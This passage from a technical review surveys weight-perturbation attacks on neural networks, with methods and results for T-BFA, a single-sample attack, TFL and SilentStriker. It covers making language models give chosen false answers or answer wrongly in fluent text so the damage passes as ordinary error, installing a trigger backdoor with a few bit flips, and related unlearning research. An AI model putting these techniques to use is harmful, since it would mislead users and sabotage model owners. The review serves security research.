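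Larger models have not been harder to break with attacks that target the few most critical weights. Of the three reasoning models that Galil and colleagues tested, the largest, with 30 billion weights, needed the fewest sign reversals. Guo and colleagues ruined models with 1.7 billion and 14 billion weights by flipping a single bit in each, and Qwen3-14B had more critical bits than Qwen3-4B. Extra weights can help a model tolerate thousands of scattered errors, but they offer little protection if every token still depends on a handful of weights in the early blocks.

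## Can the damage be confined to one task or class?

An attacker can confine most of the damage to one class, one image or one answer by also accounting for harm to everything else when choosing which weights to change. The most selective published attack changed a network's label for one chosen photograph and reduced overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Attacks on a whole class have done much more harm outside that class, and attacks on single answers from language models seem to damage related knowledge. Further evidence comes from machine unlearning, in which a model's owner erases something the model has learned.

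### Scoring weights against everything else

A weight can score highly for the target task or class because it matters to every task. For example, weights that detect edges help a network recognise hens and everything else. An attacker who ranks weights only by their score for the target will often pick these shared weights and break the whole network. A selective attack therefore has to score each weight twice, on examples of the target and on examples of whatever the attacker wants to spare.

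Suppose that reversing the signs of three weights, one at a time, would raise the loss as follows:

| Weight | Rise in target loss | Rise in other loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 12 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.098 | 50 |

Weight A has the highest target score but is the worst choice for a selective attack, because it does twice as much damage elsewhere. Subtracting the scores ranks B first, and dividing them ranks C first. If the attacker can change only one weight, B is better because it harms the target six times as much as C. An attacker who could change six weights like C would do the same harm to the target as B, but would raise the other loss by about 0.012 instead of 0.05.

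The attacker can also multiply the other loss by a constant before subtracting, to set how much collateral damage counts. If the constant is 20, B's difference drops to −0.4 and C ranks first with 0.06. The ratio needs no constant, but it can favour weights that barely change either loss. A weight that raises the target loss by 0.0001 and the other loss by 0.000001 has a ratio of 100, higher than any weight in the table. A ratio rule therefore also needs a minimum target score.

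An advantage of the ratio is that it doesn't depend on the kind of change. The quadratic estimate for setting a weight to zero is ½θ²H_ii, so θ² cancels when the target's estimate is divided by the other tasks' estimate. θ² also cancels for sign reversals, and the size of the noise cancels for added noise. In each case, only the ratio of the two curvatures remains.

Instead of scoring weights separately, the attacker can search for changes that minimise a joint objective:

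loss for giving the target the wrong answer + λ × loss for giving everything else the right answer

The constant λ again sets how heavily collateral damage counts. The attacker can measure this sum after each candidate change, so the search accounts for how changes combine.

Damage from small weight changes should be easier to confine than damage from large ones. At a minimum of the overall training loss, the gradients from all the examples average to zero. If the target makes up 1% of the data and has a gradient of 0.99 for some weight, the average gradient over the rest of the data must be −0.01. A small step that raises the target's loss therefore slightly lowers the average loss on the rest. With a large change, such as flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight, curvature matters more and both losses can rise.

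### One class of images

*T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) adapts the Bit-Flip Attack to make a network label every image of one class as another. The search still tests one candidate bit per layer and keeps the best, but it now lowers the attacker's loss instead of raising the ordinary loss. The basic version computes this loss only on images of the chosen class. The stealthy version adds the loss on other images with their correct labels.

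They tested both versions on ImageNet by trying to turn hens into geese. The search used 25 photographs of hens, and another 25 measured its success. The networks had 8-bit weights, and the figures are averages over three runs:

| Network | Version | Flips | Hens labelled as geese | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | basic | 16.7 | 100% | 69.2% → 32.1% |
| ResNet-18 | stealthy | 27.3 | 100% | 69.2% → 59.5% |
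| ResNet-34 | basic | 9.3 | 100% | 75.5% → 23.7% |
| ResNet-34 | stealthy | 40.3 | 100% | 75.5% → 58.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | basic | 13.0 | 100% | 72.0% → 1.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | stealthy | 45.3 | 98.7% | 72.0% → 34.0% |

The penalty for collateral damage preserved a great deal of accuracy but required more flips. Even so, the stealthy attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by 14% in relative terms. The network got about 4,900 more of the ImageNet test set's 50,000 photographs wrong, although the attack targeted only hens, which account for 50 of them.

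Rakin and colleagues argue that larger networks have less collateral damage because they have more room to satisfy both parts of the objective. MobileNetV2, the smallest of the three, lost the most accuracy. But ResNet-34 has about twice as many weights as ResNet-18 and lost more accuracy, so size can't be the whole explanation. MobileNetV2's design may also contribute, since its mixing layers can spread an error in one channel to all the others.

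On CIFAR-10, most pairs of classes needed fewer than ten bit flips, but the collateral damage varied widely between pairs. The stealthy attack reduced ResNet-20's accuracy from 91.9% to between 31.3% and 88.3%, and VGG-11's from 91.6% to between 48.3% and 90.1%. It redirected at least 93% of the chosen class in every case. Rakin and colleagues quote the 88.3% when they compare T-BFA with earlier attacks, but that is the best result for ResNet-20, and an attacker with a particular pair in mind should expect a much lower figure.

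### One image

Misclassifying a single image requires less change. The single-sample attack by Bai and colleagues alters only the network's last layer, which multiplies a list of features by a row of weights for each class and adds up the results. The attack changes only the rows for the image's correct class and the class the attacker wants.

The best weights to change are attached to features that are strong in the chosen image and weak elsewhere. Suppose a feature has a value of 3 on the chosen image and averages 0.1 on other images. Raising its weight by 1 in the wanted class's row adds 3 to that class's score on the chosen image, but an average of only 0.1 on other images.

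The loss for the chosen image is

max(τ + δ − p_target, 0) + max(p_source − τ + δ, 0)

Here p_target and p_source are the image's scores for the wanted class and the correct class, τ is the highest score any class except the correct one had before the attack, and δ is a safety margin. Suppose the network gives an image of a cat scores of 9 for cat, 7 for dog and 2 for horse, and the attacker wants it classified as a horse. Then τ is 7, and if δ is 1, the loss reaches zero once the horse score is at least 8 and the cat score is at most 6. The attack adds to this the ordinary loss on a few hundred other images and limits the number of flips.

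Trying every combination of bits is impossible. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, two rows of 512 weights contain 8,192 bits, and there are about 5 × 10²³ ways to choose seven of them. Bai and colleagues therefore let each bit b_i take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, and add the condition

Σ (b_i − ½)² = V/4

where V is the number of bits. Each term is at most ¼, so the sum can reach V/4 only if every bit is exactly 0 or 1. They solve the problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It repeatedly lowers the loss by gradient descent, finds the nearest points that satisfy each condition, and increases the penalty for any remaining disagreement. The gradient steps are approximate, so the method has no guarantee of converging, but it did so in practice.

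Unlike T-BFA's search, which fixes one bit at a time, this method chooses all the bits together. Bai and colleagues compared the two attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, using 8-bit networks:

| Network and dataset | Attack | Flips | Success | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | single-sample | 5.6 | 100% | 92.16% → 88.20% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | T-BFA | 9.9 | 98.7% | 92.16% → 87.56% |
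| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | single-sample | 7.4 | 100% | 93.20% → 86.06% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | T-BFA | 14.5 | 96.7% | 93.20% → 89.83% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | single-sample | 7.4 | 100% | 69.50% → 69.41% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | T-BFA | 24.6 | 79.3% | 69.50% → 68.71% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | single-sample | 69.9 | 100% | 73.31% → 73.28% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | T-BFA | 363.8 | 84.5% | 73.31% → 73.09% |

The single-sample attack always succeeded and needed fewer flips. It was also more selective in three of the four cases; the exception was VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

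With 1,000 classes, overall accuracy on ImageNet shows little about damage to any one of them. The loss of 0.09 points amounts to 45 photographs out of 50,000, and each class has only 50, so the network could be misclassifying most of the chosen image's class. On CIFAR-10, where each class is a tenth of the test set, altering the rows for two classes lowered overall accuracy by four to seven points. Accuracy on those two classes would be a better test of selectivity.

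Bai and colleagues also used this method to install a trigger, a small patch meant to make the network assign any image containing it to the attacker's chosen class. In ResNet-18 on ImageNet, an average of 3.4 bit flips caused 95.6% of images with the patch to be assigned to that class and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 0.05 percentage points.

### One answer from a language model

*TFL* describes an attack that makes a language model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. The tests used two questions, one about the first president of the United States and one about the world's highest mountain. The false answers were plausible ones, such as William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo.

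The attack flips one bit per round. It first shortlists 100 bits with the same score as SBFA, the single-bit attack on language models. It then tries each flip and calculates

relative fall in the loss on the false answer − relative fall in accuracy on general-knowledge questions

A flip that cuts the false answer's loss by 40% and general accuracy by 10% scores 0.3. One that cuts the loss by 60% and accuracy by 50% scores 0.1, although it does more for the attacker's main aim. The written instructions are to pick the flip with the lowest score, but under the printed formula the best flip has the highest score.

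In the main tests, the attack could change only the last layer, which turns the model's hidden state into a probability for each token. It produced the false answers in all three models. *TFL* gives no accuracies for the undamaged models, but Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, tested the same three in 8-bit form. The table puts their figures before the arrow and the accuracy after the TFL attack behind it, in per cent:

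| Model | Flips | Reading comprehension | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 49.3 → 56 | 65.7 → 65 | 74.8 → 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 68.2 → 76 | 76.0 → 81 | 70.9 → 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 65.1 → 62 | 83.2 → 65 | 74.7 → 52 |

Several scores are higher after the attack, which must be because the two groups ran the tests differently. The comparison is therefore rough, but trivia scores are at least 22 points lower in every model. *TFL*'s own results suggest that much of this damage is real. Qwen3-8B scored 62% on trivia after an attack on the mountain question alone, and 49% after a single flip aimed at the president question. Since the mountain attack probably didn't improve the model's general knowledge, the single flip probably lowered its score by about 13 points or more.

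Trivia may suffer most because the flips are in the last layer. Changing a weight there raises or lowers a token's score in many contexts, so a flip that promotes "William" as the first president could also promote it as the answer to other questions about people.

Implausible answers were harder to install. Making Qwen3-8B answer "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 flips instead of four, and the altered model then scored 60% on mathematics and 32% on trivia. Plausible wrong names need fewer flips because the undamaged model already assigns them some probability.

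*TFL* also reports what happens without the penalty for collateral damage:

| Model | Layers searched | Mathematics, with penalty | Mathematics, without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | last | 65% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | all | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | last | 81% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | all | 85% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | last | 65% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | all | 62% | 4% |

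The penalty made a large difference in DeepSeek. Without it, the attack on all layers failed even after 50 flips. Llama lost all its mathematical ability whenever the search covered every layer, even with the penalty. The penalty for Llama relied on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that can miss this kind of damage. Restricting the attack to the last layer protected Llama far better than the penalty did.

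### Wrong answers in fluent text

SilentStriker aims for a different kind of selectivity, in which the model answers incorrectly on every subject but still writes normal sentences, so that users mistake the damage for ordinary errors.

The usual way to ruin a model's answers is to raise its loss on correct text. But this also raises perplexity and makes the writing less natural. Xu and colleagues avoid the conflict by suppressing only the words that carry the answer. They record the undamaged model's answers to two simple questions, then remove function words such as prepositions and pronouns. For a question about the tallest mountain, the remaining words include "Everest", "Himalayas" and "Nepal". The attack minimises

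(sum of the probabilities of these words at every position)² + perplexity

It flips ten bits at a time in whichever part of the model gives the lowest total, then recalculates the gradients. After 50 flips, five 8-bit models changed as follows:

| Model | Mathematics accuracy | Naturalness of mathematics answers, out of 100 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 72.3% → 12.3% | 78.1 → 60.5 | 24.7 → 74.2 |
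| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.7% → 7.6% | 66.0 → 63.0 | 19.5 → 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% → 8.7% | 83.4 → 66.8 | 23.9 → 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2% → 0.0% | 91.2 → 60.8 | 28.1 → 114.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% → 9.1% | 83.8 → 61.2 | 11.0 → 65.7 |

Reading comprehension and trivia also collapsed, although the attack had used only two questions.

Both parts of the objective are necessary. Without the perplexity term, Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics accuracy fell to zero, but its naturalness score dropped to 8.5 and its perplexity rose to about 22,000. Without the term for key words, accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

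The evidence that the damaged models remain fluent is weaker than the evidence of damage. GPT-4o, another language model, scored the text for naturalness and was told to be as generous as possible. It could give scores between 60 and 80 to text with clear grammatical errors, or even to meaningless text with recognisable phrases. Most of the damaged models' scores on mathematics are near the bottom of that range. After the attack, Llama-3.1-8B named Mauna Kea as the tallest mountain, which a reader might accept as an ordinary mistake. Few readers would accept its answer when asked for the boiling point of water, which was that it was hoping for something like 0.7C or 1.2C.

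### Evidence from machine unlearning

A model's owner may want to erase a class or a set of examples, for instance because someone has asked for their data to be deleted. The owner then has the same technical problem as the attacker, which is to remove one ability and keep the others.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method by Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, applies the ratio rule directly. It takes the Fisher scores that elastic weight consolidation uses to protect weights, and uses them to find weights to shrink. For each weight it compares F_forget, the score on the data to erase, with F_all, the score on all the training data. If F_forget is more than α times F_all, the method multiplies the weight by

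β = min(λ F_all / F_forget, 1)

With α = 10 and λ = 1, the settings for most of the tests on ResNet-18, a weight with scores of 50 and 2 shrinks to 4% of its value. A weight with scores of 100 and 40 stays the same, even though its score on the data to erase is higher. These settings shrink every chosen weight to less than a tenth of its value, which is close to setting it to zero.

Foster and colleagues explain why the score on the erased data would not be enough by itself. Most weights matter at least slightly to the data being erased, so setting all of those weights to zero would ruin the network. They also ran an older method, Fisher Forgetting, which adds noise to every weight according to its relative importance instead of selecting a few. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

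| Network | What is erased | Method | Erased data | Retained data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | rockets, one of 100 classes | dampening | 80.9 → 0.0 | 76.3 → 74.5 |
| ResNet-18 | rockets, one of 100 classes | Fisher Forgetting | 80.9 → 0.0 | 76.3 → 1.2 |
| Vision transformer | rockets, one of 100 classes | dampening | 94.7 → 0.0 | 88.9 → 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | sea, part of a broader class | dampening | 96.3 → 75.4 | 82.4 → 81.7 |
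| ResNet-18 | 100 random images | dampening | 95.3 → 93.6 | 90.7 → 88.7 |

Dampening 1.7% of ResNet-18's weights, or roughly 190,000, removed all of its ability to recognise rockets and reduced its accuracy on everything else by only 2.3% in relative terms. An attacker who can edit the model file could change that many weights, but one who relies on a few bit flips could not.

The last two rows show the limits of the approach. The network still recognised three-quarters of the sea images after erasure because they resemble other images in the same broad class. Erasing 100 random images lowered accuracy by about two points on both the erased and the retained data, so the effect was not selective. That would be a failure for an attacker, but it is a reasonable result for unlearning, because a network retrained without those images still recognised 94.1% of them.

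Cha, Cho and colleagues, in *Learning to Unlearn*, set themselves the attacker's version of this problem, which is to make a network misclassify particular images. They train it to get those images wrong while penalising changes to other weights:

penalty = Σ (1 − Ω_i)(θ_i − θ_i,old)²

Ω_i is the weight's Memory Aware Synapses score on the chosen images, scaled between 0 and 1 within each layer. Weights that matter to those images can change freely, while the penalty limits changes to the rest. The method uses no other training data, so it cannot measure whether a weight also matters to other images. In place of that data, Cha and colleagues alter the chosen images slightly until the network misclassifies them, then train it to keep assigning those wrong classes to the altered images.

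Accuracy on the chosen images fell to zero in most cases and below 4% in all the cases in the table, which gives accuracy on ordinary test images in per cent:

| Dataset | Images chosen | Before | No protection | Altered images | Altered images and importance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 92.6 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 92.6 | 6.5 | 36.7 | 45.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 77.1 | 48.1 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
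| CIFAR-100 | 256 | 77.1 | 1.7 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet | 16 | 76.0 | 56.7 | 70.4 | 70.8 |
| ImageNet | 256 | 76.0 | 0.5 | 38.3 | 56.5 |

The importance penalty helped in all 12 combinations that Cha and colleagues report, by an average of 5.9 points. Some of that gain may come from limiting how far the weights move. Comparing it with a penalty of the same overall strength, spread evenly over all the weights, would show how much the importance scores add.

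Even with both protections, making the CIFAR-10 network misclassify 16 images lowered its test accuracy by 13 points and its accuracy on the remaining training images from 99.6% to 85.8%. The weights that help the network recognise one picture of a cat also help it recognise other cats, so when an attack targets scattered images, few weights affect only those images.

In language models, Datta and colleagues used Weight-Adjusted Gradients to decide which layers to update while erasing a tenth of TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. The starting point was a standard method that raises the loss on the erased material and lowers it on the rest. They restricted it to the three-quarters of layers with the most high-scoring weights. They report a truth ratio instead of accuracy, which rises as the model stops preferring true answers to false ones:

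| Model | Layers updated | Truth ratio on erased material | Usefulness on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | all | 0.497 | 0.565 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | chosen 75% | 0.589 | 0.562 |
| Gemma3-12B | all | 0.289 | 0.532 |
| Gemma3-12B | chosen 75% | 0.360 | 0.589 |

Updating the chosen layers improved forgetting in both models without a clear loss elsewhere. But this is only modest evidence for selecting individual weights, because the method still updates most of the model. Updating a random 75% of layers would be the natural control.

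### Does the lost behaviour come back?

Brief retraining often restores what unlearning removed. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) reports on networks in which unlearning had reduced accuracy on one class of handwritten digits or clothing to zero or near zero. Refitting only the last layer on examples of every class raised that accuracy to between 93% and 99%.

Networks retrained from scratch without the class reached 92% to 95% after the same refit, because features learned from other images are good enough to recognise it. The refit therefore doesn't prove that the unlearned networks had kept the class. A stricter test used a single linear map to convert each network's features back into the original network's features. On digits, this recovered 84% to 97% of the erased class in the unlearned networks and 59% in the retrained one, so the unlearned networks had kept something specific to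 the class.

Two other 2026 papers support this. *Forgotten but Recognizable* reports that new classifiers could often still identify erased classes from a network's features, even when the network had been retrained without those classes. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, changing only the last layer reduced accuracy on an erased CIFAR-10 class to zero while keeping about 93% on the others. A network can therefore have zero accuracy on a class even if it has lost only the connection between intact features and the label. The single-sample attack changes only the last layer, so refitting that layer on clean data should undo it.

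*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that language models treated with several common unlearning methods rapidly regained the erased knowledge when trained on it again. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), even training on harmless text that does not contain the erased material can bring it back.

Retraining does not always restore what was erased. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a model that handles images and text was retrained on 20% of the erased material, and its accuracy on that material rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned a class with generators that had never seen it. After brief retraining, the unlearned generators produced less of the class than the others did for digits, but more for faces. Each result came from a single run, but the contrast suggests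 that recovery depends heavily on the data.

### Uneven damage without a target

Untargeted weight changes can also harm some examples more than others. Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and repeatedly damaged copies of it. In some copies they reset a random subset of the weights to new starting values. In others they set the smallest weights to zero and returned the rest to their values from before training.

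An example counted as difficult if it was among the 10% with the smallest gap between the network's top two scores. In a separate experiment, 10% of the training images had random labels. Both kinds of damage hurt performance on the difficult and mislabelled examples more than on the others, even when the undamaged network had learned every example perfectly.

Damage changes the answer more often on difficult examples partly because of how they are defined, as images with a small gap between the top two scores. Damage that shifts the scores by about 1 will change the answer on many images with a gap of 0.5 but on few with a gap of 5. The result for mislabelled images is more informative, because Zhou and colleagues chose those at random. A network has to memorise each wrong label individually, and such memories seem to be more fragile than patterns shared by many examples.

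An attack on a class that is hard to classify could look selective even if the choice of weights contributed nothing, because random changes may also harm that class more than others. A control that changes random weights should therefore measure accuracy on the target and on everything else separately. If random changes reduce accuracy on the target class by 40% and on other classes by 10%, an attack that causes the same reductions is no more selective than random changes.

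## How reliably do the scores find the weights that matter?

Importance scores can find a few weights that wreck a network when changed, but they are much less reliable at ranking all its weights. The most direct evidence concerns the simplest score, magnitude. In image networks, most of the largest weights are not among the most important, yet changing the largest weights together does severe damage.

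### Testing weights one at a time

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) set each weight of a trained network to zero in turn and recorded the accuracy, to check whether the weights whose removal lowered accuracy the most were also the largest. They used ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and LeNet-5, a small early design, with photographs from CIFAR-10 and the 100-class Mini-ImageNet.

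At best, slightly more than 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the most important tenth, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues also report low overlaps for each of the other nine tenths, but their printed formula would make the ten figures average 100%, so they must have calculated them another way. This discrepancy does not affect the figure for the top tenth.

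The 25% may still understate how well size predicts importance. The test set had 6,000 photographs and ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so many weights must tie in importance, and their order is arbitrary. If only 1% of the weights change any answer when removed, the "most important tenth" consists of that 1% and an arbitrary 9%, and even a perfect score would overlap with it by only about 18%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of single weights are close to noise in the ResNets, and consider the comparison most reliable in small networks. The overlap was 42% in a LeNet they trained on charts of futures prices, although that network's accuracy was only about 54%.

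Their second experiment sorted the weights into ten groups by size and changed a whole group at once. The table gives the accuracy lost in percentage points, with the result for adding or multiplying first and the result for subtracting or dividing second:

| Network and dataset | Largest tenth, add / subtract | Random tenth, add / subtract | Largest tenth, multiply / divide | Random tenth, multiply / divide |
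|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 45.2 / 38.4 | 6.3 / 7.4 | 74.4 / 79.3 | 5.1 / 3.3 |
| ResNet-18, Mini-ImageNet | 32.9 / 15.7 | 10.7 / 2.4 | 63.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 2.5 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 33.8 / 39.5 | 7.6 / 4.9 | 66.6 / 71.9 | 3.4 / 3.9 |
| ResNet-50, Mini-ImageNet | 36.2 / 40.4 | 4.3 / 4.5 | 64.0 / 55.6 | 4.6 / 4.5 |

The paper's summary gives losses of 45 to 80% for the largest tenth and 3 to 7% for random weights, which roughly matches the first row. The full ranges are wider, at 16 to 79 points for the largest tenth and 2 to 11 points for random weights.

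Multiplication exaggerates the contrast because it changes large weights more. Doubling a weight of 0.5 moves it fifty times as far as doubling a weight of 0.01. Addition and subtraction move every weight equally, but perturbing the largest tenth still reduced accuracy three to nine times as much as perturbing the random tenth. Part of that gap may come from where the weights are in the network, because Galil and colleagues found that large weights tend to concentrate in the early layers of image networks, whereas the random tenth came from the whole network.

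However, when Chen and colleagues subtracted a constant from weights in ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet, changing any of three groups of small weights lowered accuracy by 21.37 points, more than changing the largest tenth did. The identical figures look more like an error or a floor than separate measurements, and Chen and colleagues treat their results for small weights as only suggestive. They also state, only in their summary and without supporting figures, that about a third of the largest tenth barely matters.

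In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues set one group to zero, held it there and retrained the rest of the network for 20 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, after losing the largest tenth, but recovered after losing any other tenth. The paper's summary gives the lasting loss as only 10 to 20%, which does not fit these results. When they divided the largest tenth more finely, the permanent damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%, or roughly 11,000 weights in ResNet-18. They suggest that the network may have lost too much capacity, but 0.1% of the weights is very little capacity. A bigger concern is that they report no spread between runs, so a retraining run that happened to fail could be mistaken for an irreplaceable band of weights.

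### Why a poor ranking can still guide an attack

A score can help an attacker even if its top tenth of weights overlaps with the most important tenth no more than chance would predict. Suppose a network has 10 million weights, and changing any one of 1,000 critical weights ruins it. Suppose also that each of a score's ten highest-ranked weights has a 20% chance of being critical, and that the rest of its ranking is random. An attacker who changes those ten weights has an 89% chance of hitting at least one critical weight, compared with 0.1% for ten random weights. The overlap would still be about 10%, the same as chance.

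The misses hardly hinder the attacker, because most weights hardly matter. Reversing the signs of weights chosen by size broke the language model Qwen3-4B only after 14 changes. Many of those changes may have been misses, but 14 is still a tiny number in a model with 4 billion weights. Misses matter far more in pruning, because a program that deletes half of a network's weights has to be right about millions of them.

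### Where the scores disagree

In many image networks, Galil and colleagues did the most damage by changing weights in the first few layers. Datta and colleagues found the most extreme Weight-Adjusted Gradients mostly in the last layers of language models. In Gemma3-12B, as many as 6,665 of the roughly 24,000 weights they masked were in a single late layer that holds about 2% of the model's weights.

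Architecture alone does not explain the difference, because other attacks on language models work best near the input. Super weights are typically in early blocks. When Galil and colleagues restricted sign reversals to the first five blocks, the reversals were more effective in two of three language models. The exception was Qwen3-4B, one of the models in which Datta and colleagues found late weights. Individual models may therefore differ even when their designs are similar.

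The type of change probably doesn't explain this difference in location either, because the super weight experiments and the masking experiments both set weights to zero but found sensitive weights at opposite ends of the model.

The score itself seems the most likely cause, and even a single score can point to different layers. When Datta and colleagues averaged the size of their scores over each layer, the averages were highest in the middle layers for coding and mathematics and in the early layers for everyday reasoning. A few extreme weights in a late layer barely affect that layer's average.

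High scores also don't necessarily mark a model's weakest point. In ShuffleNetV2, reversing the largest weights did almost no damage. Changing weights in the late layers of language models does cause collapse, but it took about 1,500 of them to break LLaMA3.2-3B. A direct test would use the same score to select weights from the early and late layers of one model, attack each set separately, and compare the damage.

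### Changes too large for the estimate

Scores based on derivatives describe the loss only near the current weights, but many attacks move weights much further. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) tested this limit in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* by removing most of the weights from small image networks. When they scored the weights once with Optimal Brain Damage and removed them all at once, the loss diverged in all five runs. Removing the weights in up to 140 steps, with new scores at each step, drastically reduced the rise in loss.

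Adding the gradient to the score also helped. In a network for handwritten digits, removing weights raised the loss by 1.83 when they were chosen by curvature alone, and by 1.05 when they were chosen by curvature and gradient together. Curvature scores assume that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which stops being true after the first weight is removed. An attacker who changes several weights has the same problem, so it helps to recalculate the scores after each change, as the Bit-Flip Attack does.

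A score that multiplies weight by gradient could rank a super weight much too low, because it estimates the effect of removing a weight from the effect of a tiny change. In the earlier example, one spike made normalisation shrink all the other numbers to about a sixteenth of their size. Making the weight behind the spike 1% smaller increases the other numbers by about 1%. At that rate, removing the weight would double them, but removing it makes them nearly sixteen times as large.

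Researchers can check for this error by comparing the estimates with the measured effect of removing weights. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) compares two scores for each weight. The first is the average squared change in the output when the weight is set to zero. The second is a first-order estimate of the same quantity, θ² times the average squared gradient of the output, where θ is the weight's value.

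### Weights that matter only in combination

A score that rates one weight at a time can miss a backup, a part of the network that takes over when another part fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find backups in transformers, the design behind most language models. The method measures the effect of removing a component from the intact model, then measures it again after removing other components. If the effect grows, for example from 0.1 to 2.0, the component is probably a backup, which an attacker who looked only at the first measurement would ignore.

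The effects of changing two high-scoring weights can also cancel each other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) considers a case in which removing either of two components changes the output, but removing both does not. Both would score highly, yet an attacker who removed both would achieve nothing. Two sign reversals in one image kernel can partly cancel in the same way.

Because of these interactions, each change can alter the importance of the remaining weights. However, the top of the ranking, which is all an attacker needs, may be fairly stable. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) compares rankings before and after pruning a language model and finds that the most and least important weights tend to keep their places.

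### Scores from the wrong data

Datta and colleagues calculated their gradients on examples of the same task they then tested. The layers with the highest average scores varied by task, so an attacker who scored weights on mathematics to damage everyday reasoning might choose the wrong weights.

Scores computed from random input can also miss the weights that matter. When the attack by Galil and colleagues could target any layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using gradients from random tokens to choose weights made it far weaker than choosing them by size alone, although the gradients made it stronger on Qwen3-4B.

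### Rescaled layers

Rescaling the weights that enter and leave a ReLU neuron can change how the weights rank by size without changing what the network computes. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) randomly rescaled a trained ResNet-18. Pruning by size then removed different weights, and test accuracy dropped sharply. An attacker who ranks weights by size would also pick different targets in the original and rescaled networks, even though the two behave identically.

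Scores based on a neuron's activity can have the same weakness. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that when neurons are ranked by the variance of their outputs, rescaling can produce any order.

Gonon and colleagues propose a score called path-magnitude that avoids the problem. A path runs from an input to an output through one connection per layer, and its value is the product of the weights along it, ignoring signs. A weight's score is the sum of the values of all paths through it. If a weight of 0.5 enters a neuron whose only outgoing weight is 4, the path has a value of 2. Multiplying the first weight by ten and dividing the second by ten gives 5 and 0.4, so the value is still 2.

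Path-magnitude needs no data, so it would suit an attacker who can read only the weights. For inputs between −1 and 1, a weight's score is also an upper limit on the total change in the outputs when that weight is set to zero. The proof requires that no weight changes sign, but a sign reversal is equivalent to setting the weight to zero and then to its negative value. Each step meets the condition, so the limit for a reversal is twice the score. Because these are only upper limits, a weight with a high score may still be harmless. The theory does not cover attention, so it does not apply to most language models.

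Ranking weights by size probably works as well as it does because of weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. For a ReLU neuron, the penalty is lowest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares, so weight decay discourages the extreme rescalings that would mislead an attacker.

### How large a change must be

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the smallest change to one layer's weights that produces a chosen new output. For a single input to the network, their formula reduces to

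size of smallest weight change = size of the required change in the layer's output / size of the layer's input

The size of an input or a change here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a layer's input has a size of 10 and its output has to change by 2, the weights have to change by at least 0.2. The smallest change that achieves this is spread over many weights, in proportion to the inputs they multiply.

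An attacker who can change only one weight usually has to make a larger change, measured by Euclidean norm, than one who can change them all. With 100 equal inputs, the change needed to shift one output is ten times as large. But if one input is 500 and the other 11,007 are 1, much like the spikes in language models, changing only the weight on the large input requires a change just 2% larger. This helps explain why changing a single weight can be enough to break a language model.

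The formula can also be used to compare layers. In a five-layer network with two inputs, the minimum change that flipped one prediction was 0.421 in the first layer, 0.198 in the second and about 0.105 in the last two. The higher figure for the first layer may not contradict the evidence that early layers are the most fragile, because that layer's input was only two numbers, and a small input makes the required change larger. That evidence also comes from attacks meant to ruin thousands of predictions rather than flip one.

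For changes to any number of layers, Evans and Tanner prove a more general limit:

size of weight change ≥ margin / (√2 × L)

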